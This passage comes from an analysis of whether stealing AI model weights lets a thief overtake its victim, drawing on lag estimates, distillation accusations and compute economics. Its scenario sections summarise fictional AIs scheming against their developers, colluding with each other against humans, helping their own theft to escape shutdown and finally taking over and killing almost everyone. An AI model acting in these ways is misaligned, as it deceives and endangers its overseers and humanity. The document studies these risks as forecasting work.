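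After the scenario came out, a reader asked whether it was naive to think that China would manage to steal weights only once or twice. One author replied that China would very plausibly also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and that including only one theft had been a toss-up. The author's reasons for including only one were that OpenBrain and the American security services could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare, and that China had less to gain because it was only two or three months behind through 2027.

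The second reason is stronger than it may sound. If a thief is three months behind and needs two months to install a new model, another theft brings it at most about one month closer, and the theft may take months to prepare. A thief two months behind would gain nothing. It might do better to put the effort into its own research, the only thing that could put it ahead.

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication disagreed. The reviewer guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights again, and had become less confident that OpenBrain could prevent this. But only three main models appear in the scenario before OpenBrain's security becomes very good in December 2027, so even a thief that succeeded twice would have taken two of the three. Operations that take months can happen only a few times in a race that short.

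Faster research makes this problem worse for the thief if spying does not speed up too, as Kokotajlo's 2019 essay and a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* both argue. Suppose a thief can manage one theft every six months and does research at half the victim's speed. Between thefts, it falls 15 baseline months further behind if the victim moves at speed 5, and 60 if the victim moves at speed 20. But AI could also speed up spying, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it could supply some of the expertise needed to run a stolen model, so the thief's position may not worsen this quickly.

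Distillation is the nearest thing to repeated theft on public record, and it seems to follow the same pattern. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The institute, which campaigns for tougher measures against China, thinks repeated distillation explains this better than independent innovation does. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill.

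However, a steady lag is not good evidence of copying. Kokotajlo's two identical cars stay three seconds apart, though neither copies the other. Two countries whose research was speeding up at the same rate could show the same pattern without distillation, and papers and hiring would also help the follower. But if distillation is the main cause of the steady lag, almost two years of it have kept Chinese developers close to the frontier without giving them a lasting lead.

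A thief that got ahead would also become the best target for theft. Greenblatt expects that if Chinese companies led and kept their models secret, the United States would steal from them.

### Where a difference in speed could come from

Symmetric acceleration establishes that stealing a model is not enough to overtake its owner. Unless the thief brings a valuable discovery of its own, it must also be faster than the victim while both have the model, and the theft cannot supply that difference. The argument does not show that no such difference exists. There are five main candidates:

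| Possible difference | Why the thief might be faster | Section |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | It can run more experiments and more automated researchers | "A thief with more computing power than its victim" |
| Fewer customers | It can use more of its chips for research | "Compute spent on customers and compute spent on research" |
| Pooled national compute | A state gives one project the chips of many firms | "A state that pools its compute after a theft" |
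| Less safety work | It skips tests and precautions that take the victim time | "How much time a thief saves by skipping safety work" |
| A victim that holds back | The victim's research slows or stops | "A victim that slows down" |

Any of these would first have to make up for whatever the thief loses by having the weights without all the know-how behind them (discussed in "What a copied model gives its taker").

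## What a copied model gives its taker

A thief with exactly the same weights as its victim can still be less able to improve on them, because the victim also has the data, code and experience that produced the model, very little of which comes with the weights.

### What the file leaves out

| What the victim has | Does it come with the weights? | What the thief can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Yes | Run the model |
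| The architecture | Mostly | Copy it |
| Training data | No, apart from passages the model has memorised | Collect its own, or have the model write some |
| Training code and practice tasks | No | Have the model help write them |
| Results of past experiments | No | Run the experiments again |
| Practical know-how | Very little | Learn by trial and error, or hire people who have it |

The experimental results are probably the most expensive item to replace. A finished model reflects the choices that worked, but a thief can't tell from it which alternatives the victim tried and dropped. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can borrow much from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A stolen automated researcher could write the missing code, but it would still need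 chips to test whether an idea works.

The thief can skip the victim's original training run and continue training from the stolen weights. It would still need software that runs the model on its own chips, and practice tasks hard enough to teach the model something new. Epoch AI notes that models usually learn to reason across many kinds of problem through their own large-scale trial and error, and imitating a stronger model doesn't fully replace this.

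A thief could also overcome missing know-how in time. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, though that is a long time in a race between a thief and a developer.

Banerjee thinks a model's weights alone reveal few research insights, unless the model was trained on its developer's internal documents or kept learning while staff used it. A thief could then ask the model about the company's secrets. A reader of the post doubted that developers put such secrets in the training data, or that a thief could extract them if they did. That objection seems fair for a model on public sale, because any customer could ask the same questions. It is weaker for an internal automated researcher, which would be more useful with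 access to the company's code and past results. The developer could train the model on that material or keep it in a separate store for the model to consult. If it were stored separately, a thief who copied only the model would get a capable researcher with no information about the victim's work.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model loses its value to the thief when the victim builds a better one, or when the thief could have got an equally good one without stealing.

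The first can happen before the thief has finished installing the model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, adjusted for each test's difficulty. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scores about 154, on 11 December 2025. A thief that took it that day and needed two months to install it would have finished on 11 February 2026. Six days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores about 156. GPT-5.4 followed in March and GPT-5.5 in April.

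How long a stolen model stays ahead of free ones depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that lag held, a thief that spent two months installing a newly released model would have about two months before a free one matched it.

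Stealing an unreleased model would give the thief a longer advantage. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though possibly in an earlier version than the one Anthropic announced in April. In July, scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview around the end of December. A Chinese company that stole it in February and had it running by late April would therefore have had about eight months with a better model than any it could expect to build. But by June Anthropic was selling Fable 5, which was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and it presumably had something better in development. For most of those eight months, the thief would have been ahead of its Chinese rivals but still behind Anthropic.

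### How far behind Chinese models are

The further behind a thief is, the more a theft gives it. Estimates for China vary a lot with the test and the month.

Some analysts measure the gap in months, by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI has done this with its index for models since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used its own combined measure to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did better. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes, and Mowshowitz gave a personal judgement in *On Kimi K3*.

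| Date | Source | What the estimate uses | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Its Capabilities Index | seven months on average, between four and 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Its own measure, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | about eight months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch AI's index, for Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis's index, for Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
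| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Personal judgement of Kimi K3 | at least four months, probably six |

scaling01's two estimates for the same model differ more than threefold. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, then gave 58% of its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, while Epoch AI's index takes more account of how difficult each test is. scaling01 trusts Epoch AI's more as a measure of general ability. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed that there was much of a gap left. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes the title of Fedasiuk's report, "China has caught up in frontier AI".

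The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months. In April, according to Rosen's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress that China was about seven months behind, while Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top models at 2.7%. Both could be true, since seven months of progress may add only a few points on a test that every leading model does well on. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. By 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%.

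Within three weeks, a harder test gave a different result. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, with more private questions and more weight on long, complex tasks. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the best American model then led the best Chinese one by 12 points. By 8 December, after a burst of American releases in November, the lead was 18 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and MiniMax-M4 had 47, which is 28% lower. The rise from 12 to 18 points is better evidence that the gap has grown than the article's comparison with a four-point gap in January, because that comparison mixes two versions of the test.

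The new index includes a test of how well models do scientific research on their own. When the index launched, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on this test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Chinese developers therefore seem to be furthest behind in roughly the skill that would make an automated researcher worth stealing. Their real lag is probably larger, because these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

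### What six Chinese companies are accused of copying

The reported distillation of American models gives some idea of what copying does for a follower. The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI). The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

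Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. StepFun allegedly copied from Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model, and Alibaba allegedly did the same to improve software engineering and customer service in its Qwen models. The agencies say such companies get "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training, but they don't say how many months or dollars the companies saved.

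The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI's release dates, R1 came out in January 2025, before several of the listed models, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in August and at the end of September, after the stated period. DeepSeek updated its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. The list also includes older models, such as GPT-4o, that the original R1 could have learned from.

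China's government rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale and to companies breaking the terms of use to do it.

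Even if every accusation is true, it is hard to say how much of China's progress came from copying. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, reports that analysts do not think distillation is the only explanation, and points to the companies' efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for perhaps several-fold of a tenfold shortage of compute, but not all of it. One of its examples is a set of Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. The largest came close to R1 on a mathematics test, with 94.3% against 97.3%, but fell further behind on hard science questions, with 62.1% against 71.5%. None of the distilled models beat R1 on any of the three tests Epoch AI lists, though all were smaller than R1.

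### Whether a copier has passed its source

No Chinese developer appears to have passed the American leaders overall. Epoch AI's data run to the end of 2025, and every model that has led its index since 2023 is American. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close in July, but scaling01 notes that it lost to Fable 5 on 23 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish.

A copied model can beat its source in single skills. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, in tests by the evaluator Arena. If the agencies are right about where Moonshot got its data, Kimi K3 beat one of its sources. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Kimi K3 appeared. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only late in training, so much of Kimi K3's skill must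 have come from elsewhere.

Kimi K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Faster kernels matter more to the race than attractive web pages because they let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Kimi K3 was much weaker in other areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found it significantly below the newest leading models in cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness.

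A developer that copies a model can also surpass that model and still trail the company that made it. Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 version of Kimi K2, scores about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4o, one of Kimi K2's alleged sources, scores about 130. But by November 2025 OpenAI already had GPT-5, which scores 150.

Chinese developers' use of one another's open models is closer to weight theft in one respect, because the taker gets the actual weights. In aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, people familiar with the Chinese industry explain that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies catch up by training it further. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, while the latest DeepSeek model in the comparison scored 146. The difference is well within the margin of error,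 and Epoch AI's figures don't show how much of Kimi K2.5 came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek also publishes papers about its methods, which a victim of theft would not do. Still, the example suggests that a company with enough skill can catch up with the developer whose weights it uses when the two are otherwise fairly well matched.

### How theft would differ from distillation

Theft would probably bring a thief closer to the developer than distillation would. A distiller has to train its own model on another model's answers, and some abilities transfer badly. A thief gets the finished model with all its abilities, including the research skills in which Chinese models are weakest, and can take a model that is not on sale. The victim also can't interfere with the stolen copy, whereas it can slightly alter the answers it gives to suspected distillers, as the American agencies advise.

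In other ways, distillation is more useful to the taker than theft. The accused companies could copy from several American developers at once and do so again with each new release. A thief with one stolen model has only that model, which won't improve unless the thief improves it.

There is much less evidence about overtaking, because the models that Chinese companies allegedly copied were not full automated researchers. The companies mostly used the models' outputs to train their own. MiniMax is a partial exception because, according to the agencies, it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its internal software development. This is a small-scale case of using another company's model to help build a successor, but the agencies don't say how much it sped up MiniMax's work. The accused companies also have far less compute than the American leaders, so their failure to get ahead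 can't be attributed solely to the limits of copying.

### Always behind, or one idea away

The Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025. This is evidence that copying is not enough to get ahead, but not that copying holds followers back. Without it they might be much further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as a crackdown on distillation and limits on chips take effect. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China can do with its own talent, data and chips from what it gets from the United States, and think distillation may account for a significant part of what it gets from the United States.

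The other reading is that followers who copy also innovate, and need only one good idea to overtake the leader. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with notable inventions and argues that companies short of compute are more willing to gamble on ideas for saving it. A company with enormous training runs has more to lose if such a gamble fails. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong developers, any of which might have the idea. The people aiproem quotes are less hopeful, and think a real breakthrough would depend disproportionately on DeepSeek. Epoch AI also points out that many of the most notable advances so far came from companies with plenty of compute.

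A follower would need a very good idea to catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, in December 2024. The model scored about 8.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points. Just to draw level, a follower that far behind would have needed a discovery about as important as reasoning models that its rivals had not made.

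A theft would make the second reading more plausible by shrinking the gap that the idea has to close. At 14 points a year, a thief that spent two months installing its victim's best model would be a little over two points behind instead of eight. A much more ordinary discovery could make up that difference, if the thief found it before the victim's automated researchers did.

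## A theft played out: AI 2027 and other scenarios

A formula with two speeds and a starting gap leaves out much of what might follow a real theft. Alarmed governments could seize chips, or a model could turn against its owner. Several groups have written scenarios or run games that include such events. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. At the time, team members thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035.

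### Six months after the theft

In AI 2027, a fictional Chinese company called DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government starts merging the country's AI research into one project led by DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, which gives OpenBrain a research multiplier of 3. The estimate of 2 to 2.4 for Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that real AI is not far short of that.

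DeepCent has to get the model running on chips that are worse than OpenBrain's on average and come in several kinds that don't connect easily. AI 2027 makes this easy for the thief. Most of the problems need only effort and testing, which Agent-2 can supply, so within a month or so DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. China also still has a spy at OpenBrain until August, and learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent therefore has much of the know-how that a thief with only a copy of the weights would lack.

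DeepCent still does not catch up. By August, it has trained Agent-2 further and has a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress, while OpenBrain's is 25. The scenario describes DeepCent as two months behind and moving at about half OpenBrain's pace, though the multipliers imply slightly less than half. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress and chips the other half, as in the scenario, DeepCent's overall speed is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 and OpenBrain's is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 = 13.

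Kokotajlo's team attributes the difference mainly to compute. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. Under the square-root rule, having half as much compute would slow DeepCent's research only to 71% of OpenBrain's pace, or a multiplier of about 18. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from the models, because OpenBrain moved on to Agent-3 in March while DeepCent was still using Agent-2. Compute also explains part of this gap in models, since slower research produces a weaker model, which slows research further.

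DeepCent would find its two-month gap with OpenBrain hard to close. Its multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. If OpenBrain's multiplier then rose steadily to 25 by August, the company made about 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months. At its August pace, DeepCent would need three and a half months to make the same progress, and OpenBrain would keep advancing during that time.

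### Why the thief stays behind

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that the outcome comes down to compute, and in particular to how much of it a single project can use. The essay gives these shares of the world's advanced AI chips:

| Who has the chips | Share of the world total |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 75% |
| China, 2024 | 15% |
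| Google | about 15% |
| OpenAI | 5–10% |
| DeepSeek | barely 1% |
| Leading American project, 2026–27 (forecast) | 15–20% |
| Chinese national project, 2026–27 (forecast) | 10% |

The United States has five times as many of these chips as China. But the leading American project has at most twice as many as the leading Chinese one, because American companies split their country's chips while China pools most of its own. The two projects would be level if the American leader had only 15% of the chips and China managed to pool its entire 15%.

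AI Futures Project argues that its assumptions already favor China. In the scenario, America enforces its limits on chip exports poorly, and China pools almost all of its compute by 2027 while America pools barely any. Relaxing any of these assumptions would widen the American lead. The project also doubts that Chinese talent could make up for a shortage of chips, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

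The scenario already includes weak export controls, so they can't reverse the result by themselves, at least in 2027. AI progress would also have to be slower. If enforcement stays mediocre, AI Futures Project thinks China may be able to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict controls that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. China's advantage in electricity would also matter more by then. If AI research doesn't take off until the 2030s, the essay concedes, China "will be in a strong position".

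The forecasts behind this argument have moved both later and earlier. In July 2025 the team delayed its median date for an AI that could do all of a developer's coding by a year and a half, which by the essay's reasoning improved a Chinese thief's chances. The November 2026 update, which expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, lowered them. If the update is right, the race will take place while America still has most of the chips.

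A war over Taiwan could upset this far sooner. One reader of the essay was surprised that the scenario left out a Chinese invasion in 2025 or 2026, after which "all bets would be off". In the scenario, the Taiwanese company TSMC still supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027. Chinese hawks urge action against the island, but no invasion follows in either ending, which is a large assumption for an argument that depends so heavily on chips.

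### If the victim races on, or stops to check its model

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. They want to stop using it, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead. The theft matters here even though the thief has not overtaken OpenBrain, because a pause would have been much easier to accept if DeepCent were six months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide, and *AI 2027* has a separate ending for each choice.

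In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and uses Agent-4 to build Agent-5. By late 2027, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. China's leader, who fears both America and uncontrolled AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees.

They have misjudged who is winning, because Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4, and DeepCent's own model, DeepCent-2, has goals its makers never intended. The two AIs agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 both countries hand power to a successor the two AIs designed together, believing it will keep the peace. The thief never overtakes its victim, but this makes no difference to either, because in mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone.

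In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December the two projects have similarly capable AIs.

Judging by the scenario's figures, DeepCent may pull ahead of OpenBrain in one respect, though the scenario never describes it as ahead. In August, DeepCent's multiplier matches OpenBrain's from two months earlier. DeepCent is still two months behind in October, so by the same reckoning it has reached OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25. That would make its model slightly better than Safer-1, the model its victim is using, which has a multiplier of 20. It would still not be better than Agent-4, which OpenBrain has built but now considers too dangerous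 to run.

OpenBrain recovers because the American government helps it get more chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25%, and later by 40%. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

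A lot depends on that merger happening within weeks. Kokotajlo's team explains in its notes to *AI 2027* that this is possible because the heads of the other companies bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute, in exchange for a place in the merged project. The team first wrote the race ending, which it found most plausible, and then wrote the slowdown ending to show how things might turn out well from the same difficult start. The American lead therefore recovers partly because the writers were aiming for that outcome. The slowdown ending shows one way a victim could stop and still come out ahead, but it gives little reason to expect that a victim would succeed.

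### A second theft

The reviewer who expected China to steal the weights again also thought that *AI 2027*'s security forecast had overlooked distillation as a way of copying the later stages of a model's training, and that including it would make a moderate difference.

A later story from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), includes another theft. It keeps the original dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. It also covers what Agent-4 might do if it expected OpenBrain to shut it down.

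DeepCent starts more than six months behind and steals Agent-2, as before. In October it also gets Agent-4, which lets the theft succeed to gain an ally. Nobody in America notices. The same month, government tests find that Agent-4 is probably working against its makers, and the President orders OpenBrain to switch it off. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but by then its own model has learned enough from Agent-4 to be nearly as capable. In early November, the United States is behind China "for the first time".

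The three stories describe much the same race up to September 2027, so it is possible to see what moves the thief:

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Later scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models stolen | Agent-2 | Agent-2 | Agent-2 and Agent-4 |
| What happens to Agent-4 in America | OpenBrain keeps using it | OpenBrain shuts it down | The President orders it shut down |
| Thief's position by the end of 2027 | Three months behind | Roughly level | Ahead in early November |

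In these scenarios, the thief catches up when the victim gives up its best model, and moves ahead when it has also absorbed that model's discoveries. The later scenario changes other things too, including the number of leading American companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It also doesn't show how likely these events are, because a scenario's writers choose what happens, including whether anyone notices the theft.

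Even this thief has not quite overtaken its victim by the definition used here. Its best model is still slightly weaker than Agent-4, and it leads only because America has stopped using Agent-4. The lead may not last, because the President responds by selling most of OpenBrain's compute to an American rival, Elaris Labs, where more than 300,000 automated researchers start improving a model that the government trusts more. In the slowdown ending, America also responds to losing its lead by reallocating chips.

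### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, presents a scenario in which Chinese developers stay near the front without any theft of weights. They distill American models, smuggle chips and rent American chips in other countries. They also use American models to speed up their research, which gives them some of the benefit of a stolen automated researcher for as long as they have access to those models.

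Anthropic describes two futures. If the American government closes these routes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. If the government does nothing, or loosens the existing limits on chips, Chinese models are only a few months behind. In the introduction, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America" in this case, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones.

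Anthropic still worries about a China that is slightly behind, because it thinks China could put its models to use faster, in its army and economy as well as in cyberattacks. A country that did this well enough might gain more from the second-best model than its rival gained from the best. This is a serious reason to treat a close follower as dangerous, but it has little bearing on whether a thief could build the better model.

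Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It competes with Chinese developers for customers and has publicly condemned their distillation of American models. The policies it recommends would cut its competitors' access to chips and American models and promote American AI abroad. That doesn't make its reasoning about compute wrong, and AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI models, reasons in much the same way. But Anthropic wrote its two scenarios to support those policies and puts no probability on either scenario, so they are weak evidence for a lead as long as two years. It is more interesting that in the other future, where both groups assume poor enforcement of export controls, both have China a few months behind in 2027 or 2028.

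### Races played as games

In a scenario, one team of writers decides what everyone does, whereas the players representing China in a game are at least trying to win. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or spying on a rival, and divided up its AI research effort. Teams could keep their choices secret. A facilitator then worked out what happened, using scores for each team's budget and for its diplomatic, military and cyber power. Research progressed through a chart of technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which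 would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. When a team did its research in secret, its chance of winning often depended on how well it could hack others or keep them out. Theft seems to have mattered more here than the argument about equal acceleration implies. But the thief did not usually end up alone in front, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the last turn. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it finishing.

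The rules may have produced some of those ties. Teams moved in turns, so two that finished on the same turn counted as tied. In a real race, one might have finished weeks ahead, and that lead would determine whether it had overtaken the other.

The findings also come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited most groups by word of mouth, and many players worked on AI or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. Their results show that people who know the subject readily turn to theft when they play a government or a company in an AI race, and that a close second place can be dangerous for everyone. The results can't be used to estimate the odds that a real thief would win.

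AI Futures Project has kept running its own exercises since *AI 2027* came out. One player described two of them. In one, the American government took the dangers of AI very seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, while the American companies behaved much as the players expected real ones to, and the AIs won easily.

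China did badly in "Optimal China" because it had nothing to offer a leader that was willing to take the risk. Kokotajlo thought China could have pressed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try the game again. But the exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence. In the earlier example, a thief 20% faster than its victim needed ten months to catch up, so it would still have been behind when this game ended.

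These exercises are not an independent check on the scenario. In "Optimal China", the leading company's AIs began with about 20% of the world's chips and at one point had just over half, almost the same shares as OpenBrain in the slowdown ending. Players who start from the same distribution of chips are likely to find the same side hard to beat.

Missile strikes on data centres did upset the distribution in that game. They destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan, the largest source of new ones, became far more important because a month of its production was now a much larger share of all the chips in existence. OpenBrain's advantage in *AI 2027* rests on chips that it and other American companies have already installed. After strikes like these, a thief that secured the next few months of Taiwan's output could have more compute than its victim.

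## A thief with more computing power than its victim

A thief with more research compute than its victim could be the faster of the two, even though both have the same model.

The number of chips determines how many copies of the model can work at once, and the copies need more chips to test their ideas. Suppose an experiment takes 1,000 chips for a week. A victim with 100,000 chips for experiments can run 100 at a time, or 5,200 a year. A thief with half as many can run 2,600, and will probably find fewer ideas that work. If the victim needs three months to train a new model using such ideas, a thief with half the chips would need six, unless it had found a more efficient method.

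### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

A developer short of chips could try to compensate with more researchers, human or automated. The extra researchers could plan experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones earlier, and settle some questions by reasoning alone.

AI Futures Project thinks adding researchers without adding compute would help surprisingly little. It modelled a company whose research workforce grows a thousandfold while its compute stays the same. Every new worker is as productive as the best human AI researchers, but progress becomes only 25 times faster because the researchers have more ideas than they can test. The project adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which suggests OpenAI also thinks compute matters more.

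The 25-fold figure comes from a model, not a measurement, and the budget argument doesn't fit it very well. In a Cobb–Douglas model like Cotra's, research speed depends on labour and compute as follows:

research speed ∝ labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

A company that spends its money well will divide it between labour and compute in the ratio a to 1 − a. If OpenAI divides its budget this way, a is 1/7, and a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research only 2.7 times. For the same increase to speed up research 25 times, a would have to be about 0.47, close to the one-half that Cotra assumes. The estimate of 1/7 is probably too low, because OpenAI also uses its compute to serve customers.

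The estimates for Anthropic offer a rough check. If staff who work 12 times faster produce algorithmic gains two to three times as fast, a is between 0.28 and 0.44. This may be below one-half partly because new ideas are getting harder to find, and partly because staff overestimate how much faster they work. The evidence is thin, but it also suggests that labour is a poor replacement for compute.

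How poor depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily a producer can replace one input with another as their relative cost changes. Cobb–Douglas models assume an elasticity of 1. If the true figure is lower, extra researchers soon have little useful to do without more experiments. If it is higher, enough researchers can largely replace experiments. A standard formula covers all these cases:

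research speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where elasticity = 1/(1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the square-root rule. The table applies the formula to a thief and a victim that both have a thousand times the original labour but differ in experiment compute:

| Elasticity | Speed-up from a thousandfold increase in labour | Thief with half the victim's experiment compute | Thief with twice as much |
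|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 50% of the victim's speed | 200% |
| 1 | 32 times | 71% | 141% |
| 2 | 266 times | 98% | 103% |

AI Futures Project's estimate is close to the middle row. If AI labour can make research hundreds of times faster on existing chips, having fewer or more chips than the victim would make very little difference to a thief. With an elasticity of 2, twice the victim's experiment compute makes the thief only 3% faster. If the victim was moving at speed 5 and led by 10 baseline months, the thief would need more than six years to catch up. With an elasticity of 0.5, which makes compute much more of a bottleneck, it would need two months.

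The table assumes that both sides have the same number of researchers. That is reasonable for human staff but not for automated researchers, which need chips to run, just as experiments do. A thief with half the victim's total research compute could run half as many copies and half as many experiments. Under the formula, its research would go at half the victim's speed, whatever the elasticity. The real penalty may be smaller, because some of the victim's extra researchers would duplicate others' work. Gan's rule, which takes the square root of total research compute, gives the thief 71% of the victim's speed.

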